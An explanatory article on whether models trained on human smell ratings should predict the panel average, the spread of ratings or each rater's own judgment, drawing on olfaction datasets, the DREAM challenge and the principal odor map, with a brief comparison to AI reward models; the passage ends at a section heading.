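# What a model should learn when human raters disagree: average, distribution or individual, with the prediction of smell as the case study

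## How smells are rated, and what a learning target is

Machine olfaction is the branch of machine learning that tries to predict how people will describe a molecule's smell, and how pleasant they will find it, from the molecule's structure. Its models learn from human judgments. No instrument reliably measures how something smells to a person, so when two people disagree, there is no reliable measurement to check their judgments against. Models that learn to recognize offensive posts or helpful chatbot answers have much the same problem. A *rater* is a person whose judgments are used as data, though many papers use the terms annotator, subject or panelist.

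Forty-nine people rated, from 0 to 100, how well the word "garlic" fitted the smell of cyclopentanethiol, a small molecule that contains sulfur (Li, Panwar and colleagues, 2017, *Accurate prediction of personalized olfactory perception from large-scale chemoinformatic features*). Sixteen did not apply the word at all, nine gave it 100, and the rest fell in between. The quantity that developers train a model to predict is its *learning target*. Smell researchers have tried three targets: the average rating, which here would be a middling number that describes neither the sixteen nor the nine; the whole spread of ratings; and a separate rating for each person.

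Raters may disagree like this because they smell different things, or because they smell the same thing but use words differently. The ratings look the same either way. For another molecule, 2-acetylpyridine, about half the raters gave "warm" a zero and the other half rated it above zero. Li and colleagues suspect this happened because "warm" is an ambiguous description of a smell.

### How researchers collect smell judgments

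Most public smell databases come from expert panels or the perfume industry. GoodScents and Leffingwell, two databases of flavor and fragrance materials, list molecules alongside words such as "creamy" or "grassy". Lee, Mayhew and colleagues (2022) merged the two into a training set of about 5,000 molecules for *A Principal Odor Map Unifies Diverse Tasks in Human Olfactory Perception*. They combined spelling variants and dropped every word that occurred 30 times or fewer, which left 138 *odor descriptors*, the field's term for words that raters apply to a smell. Each descriptor is marked as either present or absent for a molecule.

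That is poor material for studying disagreement. Bierling, Croy and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of laymen olfactory perception for 74 mono-molecular odors*, criticize many expert databases for not making clear how many people labelled the odors or how their opinions were combined. A modeler using such a database cannot see where the labelers disagreed. Experts also use some words differently from untrained people. Perfumers use "musky" for a family of pleasant, powdery base notes, but the untrained raters in Keller and Vosshall (2016), *Olfactory perception of chemically diverse molecules*, used it for body odor and gave their highest "musky" rating to isovaleric acid, which experts do not call musky.

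Numerical ratings preserve more information. Andrew Dravnieks's *Atlas of Odor Character Profiles* (1985) was the standard source of such ratings for decades. *What Does the Human Olfactory System Do* (Dikeçligil and Gottfried, 2023) reports that 140 participants rated 159 odorants from 0 to 5 on 146 descriptors, including "wet dog" and "burnt rubber". *Data based predictive models for odor perception* gives 160 odorants, while Keller and Vosshall give 138 molecules, probably because they leave out mixtures and repeats. The atlas's averaged profiles were similar across different sets of raters, and researchers still use them widely.

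Keller and Vosshall instead wanted untrained raters, individual answers as well as averages, and molecules that had not been chosen for their familiar smells. Their volunteers visited a hospital clinic in New York ten times and sniffed 100 vials per visit. For each vial, the rater first answered whether there was any smell. If there was, the rater went on to a series of sliders, whose positions software converted to numbers from 0 to 100. Three sliders were for familiarity, intensity and pleasantness (a judgment of pleasantness is a *hedonic rating*), and 20 were for descriptors from "bakery" to "ammonia/urinous". The first three started at 50 and raters had to move them. The descriptor sliders started at 0 and raters could leave them there, so a zero for "garlic" may mean that the rater rejected the word or never considered it. The study covered 480 molecules at two concentrations each,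 and repeated 20 of them at both concentrations, for a total of 1,000 stimuli.

This study has three different rater counts. Sixty-one people completed all ten visits. Keller and Vosshall ranked them by how consistent their repeated intensity ratings were and by how often they rated the stronger concentration as stronger. They dropped the bottom six, who might have been malingering or had a weak sense of smell, and analyzed the other 55. The prediction contest that later used the data released ratings from only 49 people because, as Li and colleagues explain, some of the 61 had not given permission. Since performance played no part in that cut, the 49 may include some of the six people Keller and Vosshall dropped.

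Researchers train a panel to remove some of the disagreement before they collect the data. Lee and colleagues recruited 26 people around Philadelphia and taught them the intended meanings of 55 words with a reference smell for each, such as cotton candy for "sweet", a horse-sweat standard for "animal", and pennies rubbed against the skin for "metallic". They invited 18 to stay, all of whom had chosen sensible words for common smells and had a *retest correlation*, the correlation between their first and second ratings of the same items, above 0.35. The panel used the rate-all-that-apply method, in which a rater picks every term on the list that fits and scores only those terms, from 1 to 5. At least 15 panelists rated each of 400 molecules twice, which gave 660,000 data points.

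In the *Science* version of *A principal odor map unifies diverse tasks in olfactory perception*, Lee, Mayhew and colleagues (2023) treat the *panel mean*, the average rating that the group gives to one item, as the best available ground truth for a new molecule, because individuals vary while group averages stay stable when the ratings are repeated. This is a good argument that the average is reproducible, but a weaker one that the average is the smell, since the average can be stable even when people differ from each other greatly and consistently. The panel is also weak evidence of how much people in general disagree, because the researchers screened the panelists for consistency and trained them on shared references.

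Raters can rank smells instead of giving them numerical scores. In *The perception of odor pleasantness is shared across cultures*, Arshamian, Gerkin and colleagues (2022) asked 225 people from nine non-western cultures, from hunter-gatherers to city dwellers, to rank single-molecule odorants from most to least pleasant. Ranking needs hardly any shared vocabulary and removes differences in how harshly or generously people score. But it doesn't record the strength of a preference, so a rater who mildly prefers the first smell to the second produces the same data as one who loathes the second.

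Bierling and colleagues combined several response formats and tested a large sample of 1,227 participants, all in German, using 74 odorants. In the main study each person received ten odorants, eight from one of nine sets and two anchors that appeared in every set so that the researchers could compare groups. Participants first described each smell in their own words. Then they smelled it again, rated it on eight sliders, and answered yes or no to 16 descriptors from Keller and Vosshall's list. The total includes 48 patients with a reduced sense of smell and a separate group of 60 people who rated six of the odorants twice, about a week apart.

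This is nearly the reverse of Keller and Vosshall's design, in which a few dozen people each rated 1,000 stimuli, giving a modeler a lot of data on each person. Here, roughly 120 people rated each odorant, so the spread of opinion can be estimated much better, but ten smells provide very little data for learning how one person perceives smells. Which dataset is better depends on the learning target.

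### The DREAM Olfaction Prediction Challenge

DREAM (Dialogue on Reverse Engineering Assessment and Methods) runs open competitions in computational biology. *Predicting human olfactory perception from chemical features of odor molecules* (Keller, Gerkin and colleagues, 2017) reports the results of its smell contest. The organizers gave 22 teams part of the Keller and Vosshall data, covering 476 molecules, 49 raters and 21 attributes. The attributes were intensity, pleasantness and 19 of the 20 descriptors (all but "edible"). For each molecule, the teams also received 4,884 numbers that commercial software had computed from its structure, such as counts of atom types and functional groups.

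The organizers split the data by molecule. Teams trained their models on 338 molecules. The organizers used another 69 for a public leaderboard during the contest, and released those ratings towards the end so that teams could refine their models on a larger set. They kept the last 69 hidden for the final test. The same 49 people rated all three sets, so the models had to predict ratings for new molecules but not for new people.

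The first of two tasks was to predict each person's own ratings, which for 69 molecules, 49 people and 21 attributes comes to 71,001 numbers. The second was to predict the mean and standard deviation across the 49 people for each molecule and attribute, or 2,898 numbers. *DREAMTools* (Cokelaer, Bansal and colleagues, 2016) describes the scoring. For the first task, the organizers correlated predicted with actual ratings and averaged the results over the 49 people. For the second, they correlated predicted with observed means, and predicted with observed standard deviations, separately for intensity, pleasantness and the descriptors, which makes six correlations. In both tasks they then compared the correlations with what shuffled data would produce, and averaged the resulting scores.

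Together, the two tasks cover all three candidate targets, though they capture the distribution only roughly. A standard deviation summarizes spread in one number, so it cannot distinguish widely scattered ratings from ratings split into two groups. The "warm" ratings of 2-acetylpyridine look more like two groups.

### Five parts of a rating

To compare the targets it helps to write a rating as a sum. Let $y_{rit}$ be the rating that rater $r$ gives to item $i$ on occasion $t$. Then

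$$y_{rit} = \mu + a_i + b_r + d_{ri} + e_{rit}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall mean of all ratings. The item effect $a_i$ is how far above or below that mean people in general rate an item. The rater's habit of scale use, $b_r$, is a tendency to give high or low numbers to everything. The rest of a rater's departure from the average on a particular item has two parts. The *stable personal difference* $d_{ri}$ is the part that recurs when the rater judges the item again, and the *occasion noise* $e_{rit}$ is the part that does not. By convention, the item effects average to zero across items, the habits average to zero across raters, and the personal differences average to zero across raters for each item and across items for each rater.

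The table takes apart some invented pleasantness ratings, by three raters who smell two odors twice.

| Rater | Smell | Overall mean | Item effect | Scale habit | Personal difference | First rating (noise) | Second rating (noise) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | A | 50 | +20 | +10 | −10 | 74 (+4) | 66 (−4) |
| Karl | A | 50 | +20 | 0 | −5 | 59 (−6) | 71 (+6) |
| Mei | A | 50 | +20 | −10 | +15 | 77 (+2) | 73 (−2) |
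| Ines | B | 50 | −20 | +10 | +10 | 45 (−5) | 55 (+5) |
| Karl | B | 50 | −20 | 0 | +5 | 38 (+3) | 32 (−3) |
| Mei | B | 50 | −20 | −10 | −15 | 7 (+2) | 3 (−2) |

The panel mean is 70 for smell A and 30 for smell B, because everything except $\mu$ and $a_i$ cancels across the three raters. In real data the cancelling is only approximate, and it improves with more raters. Ines's two ratings of B average 50, which is 20 points above the panel mean. Half of that gap comes from her habit of giving high numbers and half from a real liking for B. Karl's first rating of A is 11 points below the panel mean, and that rating alone can't show how much of the gap will last. His second rating is 71, so most of the gap was noise. Repeated ratings matter so much because $d_{ri}$ and $e_{rit}$ cannot be separated with only one rating per person and item.

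Each term corresponds to something in the smell data. Scale habits differ widely. One of Keller and Vosshall's raters applied descriptors 508 times over the 1,000 stimuli and another 9,678 times. Three raters never used "fish", while one used it for more than half of the stimuli. Stable personal differences have at least some basis in biology, since people have about 400 working types of smell receptor and the genes for them vary. Dikeçligil and Gottfried cite work showing that variants of one receptor gene accounted for 15% of the variation in how strong people found guaiacol, which smells smoky. They caution that such strong links are probably the exception, because most molecules bind to several receptors. The order of the stimuli probably adds noise, as a moderately pleasant odor gets a better rating after a run of foul ones. Keller and Vosshall expected this effect and tried to average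 it out by giving each rater the stimuli in a different random order.

The sum simplifies scale habits by treating them as constant shifts, but people also stretch and squeeze the scale. In Li and colleagues' data, one rater spread intensity ratings evenly, another favored 100 and a third stayed around 50. Such stretching ends up in $d_{ri}$, where it can be mistaken for taste. With only two smells, for example, we can't tell whether Mei feels strongly about both or just likes using the ends of the scale.

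The choice of method also determines which terms remain. A ranking removes $b_r$, and so does a correlation computed within one rater's ratings, because adding ten to all of them doesn't change it. An *olfactory perceptual fingerprint*, which characterizes how the world smells to one person, can instead retain $b_r$. In the version that *An olfactory self-test effectively screens for COVID-19* describes, researchers subtract the group mean from a person's rating for each odorant and descriptor, then average the differences over the odorants. Averaging cancels most of $d_{ri}$ and leaves, for each descriptor, something close to the habit term.

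### Three candidate targets

In these terms, the average target is $\mu + a_i$, one number per item for all raters. For smell B it is 30, a rating that none of the three raters gave on either occasion.

The distribution target is the full set of ratings that a population would give to the item. In the first session, B's ratings were 45, 38 and 7. Scale habits, personal differences and occasion noise all affect the width of the distribution, and a model can predict that width well without separating them. When raters answer yes or no, as they did for Bierling and colleagues' descriptors, the distribution reduces to a *soft label*, which gives the share of raters who chose each answer instead of only the most common answer.

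The individual target is $\mu + a_i + b_r + d_{ri}$, which for smell B is 50 for Ines, 35 for Karl and 5 for Mei. It excludes the noise, which can't be predicted from the molecule and the person. In principle this target is more informative than the average, because one can compute the panel mean from perfect predictions for every person but not the reverse. In practice a model has to estimate the extra terms from one person's few, noisy ratings, and its estimates may be so poor that the average would be a better guess even for that person.

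Developers of AI systems face the same choice when they train on human preferences. A *reward model* learns from such preferences to score an AI system's outputs. Typically, raters see two answers to the same request and pick the better one, and the reward model learns to give the chosen answer the higher score. Developers then use the scores to train the system or to select among its answers. The usual reward model gives an answer one score for all users.

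*Pluralistic alignment* is the aim of making AI systems serve people whose values and preferences differ. It requires predicting what different people want, and the three targets apply to those predictions much as they do to smell. It also requires deciding whose judgment to act on when an AI system has to give one answer to a divided public. Smell research can avoid that decision, because predicting 5 for Mei and 50 for Ines doesn't affect either of them.

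## The case for predicting the average

Researchers who train models to predict panel means know that raters differ. They argue that one person's rating is too unreliable a target, that a reasonably large panel's average changes little when the panel smells the same molecules again, and that most people who want to know how a molecule smells can use only one answer. Lee and colleagues listed about 500,000 molecules that probably have a smell, most of which no chemist has ever made, and estimated that their trained panel would need about 70 person-years of continuous smelling to describe them all. A company searching that list for a new fragrance ingredient has to choose which molecules to synthesize, and separate predictions for fifteen people would not make that choice much easier. A perfume maker also has to choose one formula for all its buyers.

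### Squared error and the mean

The average also has a mathematical advantage. The usual way to train a model on numerical ratings is to minimize squared error, which means squaring the gap between the prediction and each rating and adding up the squares. Suppose $n$ raters give an item the ratings $y_1, \dots, y_n$, with average $\bar y$, and the model must make one prediction $m$ for all of them. Then

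$$\sum_{r=1}^{n}(y_r-m)^2=\sum_{r=1}^{n}(y_r-\bar y)^2+n(\bar y-m)^2$$

The first term on the right doesn't depend on the prediction. The second is zero when $m=\bar y$ and positive otherwise, so the mean is the best single prediction. In the invented data above, smell B got first ratings of 45, 38 and 7. Predicting their mean, 30, gives a total squared error of 818. Predicting 38 gives 1,010. It is exactly right for Karl and closer than 30 for Ines, but it increases the error for Mei from 23 to 31, and squaring gives large errors more weight.

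The same holds for a model that covers many molecules. Its best prediction for a structure $x$ is $E[y \mid x]$, the average rating people would give a molecule with that structure. The best prediction is still the mean if a developer trains the model on 49 separate ratings per molecule without identifying the raters. Even one rating per molecule can be enough if there are many molecules, because the model pools the ratings of similar molecules.

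A model trained with squared error can still make personal predictions. If it also receives the rater's identity $r$, its best prediction becomes $E[y \mid x, r]$, the individual target. The mathematics therefore supports only the claim that the mean across raters is right if everyone has to get the same prediction and the penalty for a mistake is the square of its size.

With absolute error, where a miss of 20 counts only twice as much as a miss of 10, the best single prediction is the median. That would work badly for odor descriptors. In Keller and Vosshall's data, even the rater who used the descriptor sliders most left more than half of them at zero. If most raters leave "garlic" at zero, the median is zero whether 5% or 45% of raters smelled it. The mean differs between those two cases, so it keeps some information about minorities that the median loses.

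Yes-or-no labels lead to the mean too. Developers usually train on them with a loss called cross-entropy. If a share $q$ of the answers is yes and the model predicts a probability $p$, the average loss is

$$-q\log p-(1-q)\log(1-p)$$

which is smallest at $p=q$. That share is simply the average of the answers, with yes as 1 and no as 0.

### How averaging makes ratings reliable

The *reliability* of a panel mean is the correlation to expect between the means of two separate panels of the same size that rate the same items. A standard formula gives it from the correlation between two single raters. Let $A$ be the variance of the item effects, and $W$ the combined variance of the personal differences and the occasion noise. (Scale habits drop out of a correlation.) Two raters have only the item effects in common, so their ratings correlate at

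$$\rho=\frac{A}{A+W}$$

Averaging over $k$ raters leaves $A$ as it is and divides $W$ by $k$, which gives

$$\rho_k=\frac{A}{A+W/k}=\frac{k\rho}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

The Spearman-Brown formula, which Charles Spearman and William Brown published separately in 1910, gives the reliability of an average rating from the correlation between raters. If any two raters' ratings correlate at 0.2, the mean of 15 raters has a reliability of $15 \times 0.2 / (1 + 14 \times 0.2) = 3/3.8$, or about 0.79.

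| Raters in the panel | Reliability if two raters correlate at 0.2 | Reliability if two raters correlate at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 0.77 |
| 15 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| 36 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| 49 | 0.92 | 0.97 |

Each added rater raises reliability by less than the one before. In the first column, going from 15 raters to 36 increases reliability from 0.79 to 0.90, but another 13 add only about 0.02. Five raters whose ratings correlate at 0.4 are nearly as reliable as 15 whose ratings correlate at 0.2, which is why sensory scientists spend time training small panels.

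The formula assumes that raters' departures from the item effect are independent. If something misleads the whole panel in the same way, averaging doesn't remove the shared error, and the panel mean looks just as reliable as it would without the error. The formula also counts stable personal differences as noise, so high reliability doesn't show that the average contains everything worth learning.

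Reliable panel means matter more for testing a model than for training it. During training, errors in single labels partly cancel across thousands of molecules. In a test, they lower the score of even a perfect model, and a developer can't tell from the score alone whether errors in the model or in the ratings lowered it.

### The average in the DREAM contest

Nineteen teams in the DREAM contest submitted predictions for the panel of 49 people. Keller and colleagues report that, on the 69 hidden molecules, the best predictions correlated with the panel's mean ratings at 0.78 for intensity, 0.71 for pleasantness and 0.55 for the 19 descriptors. The correlations for individual people's ratings were considerably lower, at 0.56, 0.41 and 0.21.

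Much of the gap between the scores for the average and for individuals comes from what the organizers scored the predictions against. A model's expected correlation with noisy ratings is its correlation with the noise-free quantity multiplied by the square root of the ratings' reliability. If a model tracks the item effects equally well in both tasks, and two raters correlate at 0.2, its correlation with the mean of 49 raters would be about 2.15 times its correlation with one person's ratings. The actual ratios were 2.6 for the descriptors, 1.7 for pleasantness and 1.4 for intensity. The ratio should be smaller where raters agree more, and people probably agree more about how strong a smell is than about whether it is "warm". So I would not read the contest as showing that the average is easier to learn, or that models of the average capture smell better. It does show that a modeler can score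 well by predicting the average, which is much of what its supporters want from a target.

The teams did much better on some descriptors than on others. Keller and colleagues count eight of the 19 as successfully predicted: "garlic", "fish", "sweet", "fruit", "burnt", "spices", "flower" and "sour". The hardest included "musky", "chemical", "urinous", "wood" and "warm". The successful predictions often needed very few of the 4,884 chemical features. For "fish", one feature was enough to reach 80% of the best accuracy, and intensity, the attribute that needed the most, required 15.

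For 44 of the 69 molecules, the combined models' predicted profile across all 21 attributes correlated with the observed one at more than 0.9. Part of that correlation is easy to achieve. Most average profiles probably have the same two peaks, at intensity and pleasantness, because of where the sliders started, so a model can score well by predicting a typical profile for every molecule. Keller and colleagues also ran a harder check, comparing each predicted profile with the observed profiles of all 69 molecules. The right molecule was the closest match in 14 cases, compared with about one expected from guessing, and was among the ten closest in 65% of cases.

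Models of the average also worked for people who had contributed no training data. Keller and colleagues trained a model on random sets of 25 raters and consistently predicted the mean ratings of the other 24. They then trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, on all 49 people and tested it on ratings of intensity and pleasantness that 403 other volunteers had given to 47 molecules. Fifteen of these molecules were not in the original study, so the test included new molecules as well as new raters. The model predicted the new group's average ratings well. Working for new people is a practical advantage over models of individuals, which can't tailor their predictions to a newcomer until that person has rated some smells.

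### The principal odor map

The DREAM teams mostly relied on a fixed list of chemical features. Smell is hard to predict from such a list because a small change in a molecule can greatly change its smell, and two very different molecules can smell alike. Lee and colleagues instead trained a graph neural network, which learns its own features from a molecule's atoms and bonds.

The network starts with a few numbers that describe each atom, such as its atomic number, charge and hydrogen count, and each bond, such as whether it is in a ring. It updates each atom's numbers using those of its neighbors and the bonds between them. After several rounds, an atom's numbers reflect a whole region of the molecule. The network adds these numbers up over all atoms and passes the sum through further layers, which reduce it to 256 numbers, the molecule's coordinates on the *principal odor map*. A final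 layer turns these coordinates into 138 probabilities, one for each descriptor.

Lee and colleagues trained the network on the merged GoodScents and Leffingwell labels with cross-entropy loss, so it learned how likely a molecule with a given structure is to have a given label in those databases. They used their panel only to test the network. The study is therefore good evidence that a model can match an average, but it provides no evidence that averages make better training data than individual ratings.

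Lee and colleagues deliberately chose molecules that would make the test hard. They started with a catalog of about a million purchasable chemicals and removed those that were dangerous, expensive or probably odorless. They then looked for molecules that resembled a known odorant but were predicted by a model to smell different, and for molecules that a model predicted would have a certain smell even though they resembled no training molecule with that smell. They diluted the samples to about equal strength so that panelists would not just react to intensity.

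**Screening the raters.** The 26 recruits attended five sessions from home by video call. They learned the vocabulary and took quizzes on unlabeled samples, then were told the answers and smelled the references again. They also rated 20 common smells in the first session and in each of the last two. The retest cutoff of 0.35 applied to the correlation between the last two rounds of ratings. That is a low bar for people who have just had several lessons and are rating familiar smells, which supports the claim that one person's ratings are a poor target for a model.

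The panel's mean ratings agreed between rounds much more closely than individual panelists agreed with one another. The means for the 400 new odorants correlated at 0.80 between the first and second round. By the Spearman-Brown formula, a retest correlation of 0.80 for a mean of 15 ratings implies that single ratings by two different panelists correlate at about 0.21 at most. This is an upper bound because the same people rated both times. Their stable personal differences recur in the second round and raise the retest correlation, so the means of a new panel of 15 would probably correlate with the first panel's at somewhat less than 0.80.

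This panel's means were also more repeatable than those of the 49 DREAM raters, even though averaging over 49 people should remove far more noise. The panel's training and the equalized intensities are likely reasons. But some of the extra agreement is about vocabulary. A panelist who has learned "animal" from a horse-sweat standard will use the word as the other panelists do, so the panel mean describes the smell in words as the researchers defined them.

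Lee and colleagues dropped 80 of the 400 molecules. They excluded 42 because the smell was too weak, 26 because of known or suspected contamination, one as a duplicate and one as a mistake, which accounts for only 70 of the 80. For the remaining 320, they compared both the network's predictions and each panelist's ratings with the panel mean across the 55 words.

The comparison was initially biased toward the model. Panelists picked only about three words per smell, while the network gave every word some probability, and its predictions got a positive score even after the researchers shuffled them among molecules. The researchers therefore subtracted each panelist's average profile from that panelist's ratings, and the model's average profile from its predictions, before scoring. This removes the credit for predicting a typical smell every time. That credit probably inflated the molecule-by-molecule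 correlations in DREAM.

The network came closer to the panel mean than the median panelist did on 53% of the molecules. A random forest trained on the same data, with a fixed list of molecular fragments as input, did so on 41%. With 320 molecules, chance moves the percentage by about three points, so the network is effectively tied with the median panelist, but its 12-point lead over the random forest is too large to be luck. Lee and colleagues describe their model as "roughly on par with the median human panelist". Osmo, the company that grew out of this work, later called the performance "super-human", which is too strong for a three-point margin, even setting aside what beating one noisy rater proves.

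The network beat the median panelist on 32 of the 55 words. It did best on words for smells with a simple chemical cause, such as "garlic", which usually comes from sulfur, and "fishy", which usually comes from an amine, a type of nitrogen compound. It did worst on "musk", the only word for which it fell outside the range of the human raters.

Musk is hard for the model to predict because at least five structurally different families of molecules smell musky. The panelists also agreed only weakly about musk, though they agreed well about food smells such as "nutty" and "cheesy". Lee and colleagues suggest that genetic differences may partly explain the disagreement. If so, the panel mean for a musk may combine the ratings of people who smell it clearly with those of people who barely smell it. A larger panel would make the mean more repeatable but not a better description of what anyone smells.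 The same problem affects every molecule on which raters split.

A stable average can also be wrong about a molecule if the sample is contaminated. Lee and colleagues had specialists separate 50 samples into their components and smell each one. In 18 samples a contaminant caused the odor, and in 16 the contaminant and the named molecule both contributed. The named molecule alone was responsible in only 12, and the cause was unclear in the other four. The panel described one sulfur-containing chemical as buttery, sweet and dairy, but the buttery smell came from traces of diacetyl, which smells of butter.

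Averaging would not have exposed that error, because all the panelists smelled the same contaminated sample and would have smelled it again in the second round. Removing the suspect molecules made no significant difference to the model's overall score, but treating the panel mean as ground truth for a molecule still requires trusting the supplier. Emily Mayhew, one of the study's two lead authors, said in Monell Center's *A Step Closer to Digitizing the Sense of Smell* that the team could trust the model only as far as it trusted the data used to test it.

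The researchers also built 41 sets of three molecules, each containing a known odorant, a molecule with a similar structure and a molecule with a different structure. In every set, the network predicted that the structurally different molecule would smell more like the known odorant than the similar one would. The panelists generally agreed, which suggests that the network had learned to do more than match new molecules to known ones with similar structures.

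The map was also useful for other researchers' data. Lee and colleagues used simple linear models on its coordinates to predict average descriptor ratings in the Dravnieks and DREAM data, the concentrations at which people begin to detect odors, and how similar two odors seem. These models did as well as or better than a standard model that used chemical features. Perhaps the best argument for a shared target is that a description roughly right for most people can serve many purposes, including some that its makers did not train it for. But the map leaves out concentration, which can change a smell's character as well as its strength.

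### Osmo and the average in 2026

Researchers still routinely use the panel mean. In *SCENT*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) predict smells from mass spectra, patterns of molecular fragments. An instrument can record these in seconds, so users don't need to know a molecule's structure. To test their model on the DREAM data, they averaged the ratings over the 49 people and measured how well the model predicted the 21 averages. One of their reference models is a public version of the principal odor map.

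The largest effort is commercial. Osmo, run by Alex Wiltschko, a senior author of the odor map study, left Google's Brain research team in 2022 and says it built its technology on the map. In November 2026 it presented what it calls the first foundation model for smell, a single large model that can serve many tasks. According to Le Fil IA's *Une start-up de l'olfaction affirme que son nez artificiel à base d'IA* (2026), a French summary of an *MIT Technology Review* article, about 70 trained raters in the United States and abroad supply its human data. Osmo combines their descriptions with chemical measurements from spectrometers that run continuously. The dataset has more than 10 million human labels and 800 million "olfactory tokens", which encode molecules and their concentrations. Wiltschko says the system now detects and distinguishes smells as well as an average person, and creates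 them about as well as a junior perfumer.

Wiltschko contrasts the 10 million labels with fewer than 200,000 human descriptions of odors in public databases. Such totals depend heavily on what counts as one label. Lee and colleagues got 660,000 data points from 12,000 acts of smelling because they counted all 55 words each time. Osmo's own site lists 5 million annotations, fewer than the article does, and 250,000 physical samples, which would be 20 annotations per sample. If each annotation is one chosen word, and Osmo's raters choose about three words per smell as the earlier panel did, six or seven people smelled the average sample. At a correlation of 0.2 between raters, the mean of six has a reliability of 0.6. This is guesswork, since Osmo may count differently and its raters may not have smelled every sample. Using so few raters per smell could still be a sensible way to train a model,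 which can pool similar samples, but a trustworthy test would need more.

A single answer is convenient for the company's customers, but someone has to decide whose average it should be. Le Fil IA describes a demonstration in which the system was asked for the scent of a Portuguese egg tart for men aged 18 to 23. Within minutes it produced creamy, coconut and fruity profiles, each with a formula. A perfume for that market needs to please young men on average, and ratings from 70 trained raters may be a poor guide to what those men like.

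## The case for predicting the distribution

Two molecules can have the same panel mean and very different ratings. Of the 49 "garlic" ratings for cyclopentanethiol, 16 were zero and nine were 100. If the other 24 were spread evenly over the scale, the mean was about 43 and the standard deviation about 40; whatever those 24 were, the standard deviation was at least 34. Another molecule could have the same mean with all 49 ratings between 35 and 50. A model of the average predicts 43 for both, so it misses that people disagree about the first molecule and agree that the second smells somewhat of garlic.

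A company choosing one of them for a dessert would want to know the difference. With cyclopentanethiol, nearly one customer in five might give the dessert the highest possible garlic rating, while a third might not think of garlic at all. The company couldn't learn about either group from the average.

The case for predicting the distribution is less clear for 2-acetylpyridine, which half the raters described as "warm" and half did not. Li and colleagues suspect that they split because the word is ambiguous. If so, the split mostly reflects how raters understand the English word. Predicting it would still help someone writing a product description, who would learn that "warm" means little to half the readers, but it would mislead a chemist who took it as evidence that people smell the molecule in two different ways.

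### How a model learns a distribution

With yes-or-no answers, the average is the share of raters who said yes, so it gives the whole distribution. Predicting the average and predicting the distribution differ only when raters have more than two possible answers.

If there are only a few possible answers, developers can train on soft labels. Let $q_c$ be the share of raters who chose answer $c$, and $p_c$ the share that the model predicts. The cross-entropy loss is

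$$-\sum_c q_c\log p_c=-\sum_c q_c\log q_c+\sum_c q_c\log\frac{q_c}{p_c}$$

The first term on the right is the entropy of the raters' answers, which is high when they disagree and doesn't depend on the model. The second term, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, is zero only when the predicted shares equal the observed ones. Training on each rater's answer separately gives the same loss, so a developer doesn't need to calculate the shares first. The usual alternative is a hard label, which keeps only the majority answer and so trains the model to give that answer a probability of 1, even when raters split 25 to 24.

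*Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) compares the two kinds of label on three datasets of images and text. Models trained on soft labels came closer to the raters' distributions by KL divergence and were no less accurate at predicting the majority answer. Their uncertainty also followed the raters' disagreement more closely from item to item. The KL result is the least surprising because, as *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) explains, only training on soft labels directly minimizes that measure.

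For ratings from 0 to 100, a model can predict a mean $m$ and a variance $\sigma^2$. The standard loss for a rating $y$ is

$$\frac{(y-m)^2}{2\sigma^2}+\frac{1}{2}\log\sigma^2$$

The first term penalizes a model that predicts a narrow spread when its predicted mean is far from the rating. The second stops it from predicting a very large spread for everything. On average, the loss is lowest when $m$ and $\sigma^2$ are the true mean and variance.

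This loss comes from the normal distribution, or bell curve, which fits many smell ratings badly. A bell curve with the mean and standard deviation estimated above for "garlic" would put more than a fifth of the ratings below 0 or above 100. It would also miss the cluster of 16 people at exactly zero. A developer could instead divide the scale into bins, with a separate one for zero, and predict the share of raters in each. But cross-entropy ignores the order of the bins. If every rater gives a molecule 90, a model that predicted 80 gets the same penalty as one that predicted 10.

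### Proper scoring rules

A *scoring rule* grades a predicted distribution against the answers people gave. It is *proper* if, on average, no prediction gets a better score than the true distribution, and *strictly proper* if every other prediction gets a worse one. If a rule is not strictly proper, a developer who picks the model with the best score may choose one that misrepresents what people think.

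Of the 49 raters, 33 (67%) applied "garlic" to cyclopentanethiol to any degree. The table shows how three predictions of that share score against the individual answers, with yes counted as 1 and no as 0. Lower scores are better.

| Predicted share | Average squared error | Average absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 67% | 0.22 | 0.44 |
| 100% | 0.33 | 0.33 |

Squared error, called the Brier score in this setting, is lowest when the model predicts the true share of raters who smell garlic. If most raters smell it, absolute error is lowest when the model predicts that everyone does, so absolute error isn't proper. Cross-entropy is strictly proper, like the Brier score.

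The *continuous ranked probability score* does the same job for numerical scales and takes their order into account. For a predicted distribution $F$ and an actual rating $y$, it is

$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F,y)=E|X-y|-\tfrac{1}{2}E|X-X'|$$

where $X$ and $X'$ are two independent random draws from $F$. The first term is the average distance between the predicted ratings and the actual one. The second gives the model credit for the spread it predicted, without which it would do best to predict a single value. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic simple, that the 24 people in the middle all gave "garlic" a 50. Predicting the true distribution then scores 18.5 on average, and predicting 43 for everyone scores 28. When a model predicts just one number, the score is the ordinary absolute error, so developers can compare models of the average and of the distribution on the same scale.

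Some popular checks of a model's confidence reveal little about how well it predicts a distribution. Expected calibration error, for example, tests whether the answers to which a model assigns a 70% probability are right 70% of the time. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) rejects it for data on which raters disagree because it tests only the model's top answer, so a model could pass while dividing the other 30% among the wrong answers.

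### Predicting the standard deviation in DREAM

The DREAM organizers used a simpler method, the correlation between predicted and observed standard deviations. This correlation shows whether a model ranks molecules correctly by how much raters disagree about them. It doesn't show whether the predicted standard deviations are the right size, since halving them all would leave the correlation unchanged.

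A team called IKW Allstars won this task. The dream-olfaction consortium published the code of the most successful entries. One of the winning team's notebooks, on notebook.community, gives the team's correlations on the 69 leaderboard molecules, before the final test. The notebook prints the six numbers without labels, so the table uses the order that reproduces the notebook's overall score.

| Attribute | Correlation for means | Correlation for standard deviations |
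|---|---|---|
| Intensity | 0.66 | 0.39 |
| Pleasantness | 0.52 | 0.24 |
| 19 descriptors, averaged | 0.52 | 0.48 |

The team used separate random forests for the means and the standard deviations. For the standard deviation of intensity ratings, the best settings it found limited each decision tree to two successive splits, so more complicated trees presumably didn't improve predictions for new molecules. With 69 molecules, the correlation for pleasantness is only about two standard errors above zero. The team seems to have succeeded with the descriptors, predicting their standard deviations almost as well as their means.

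### How the mean gives away the spread

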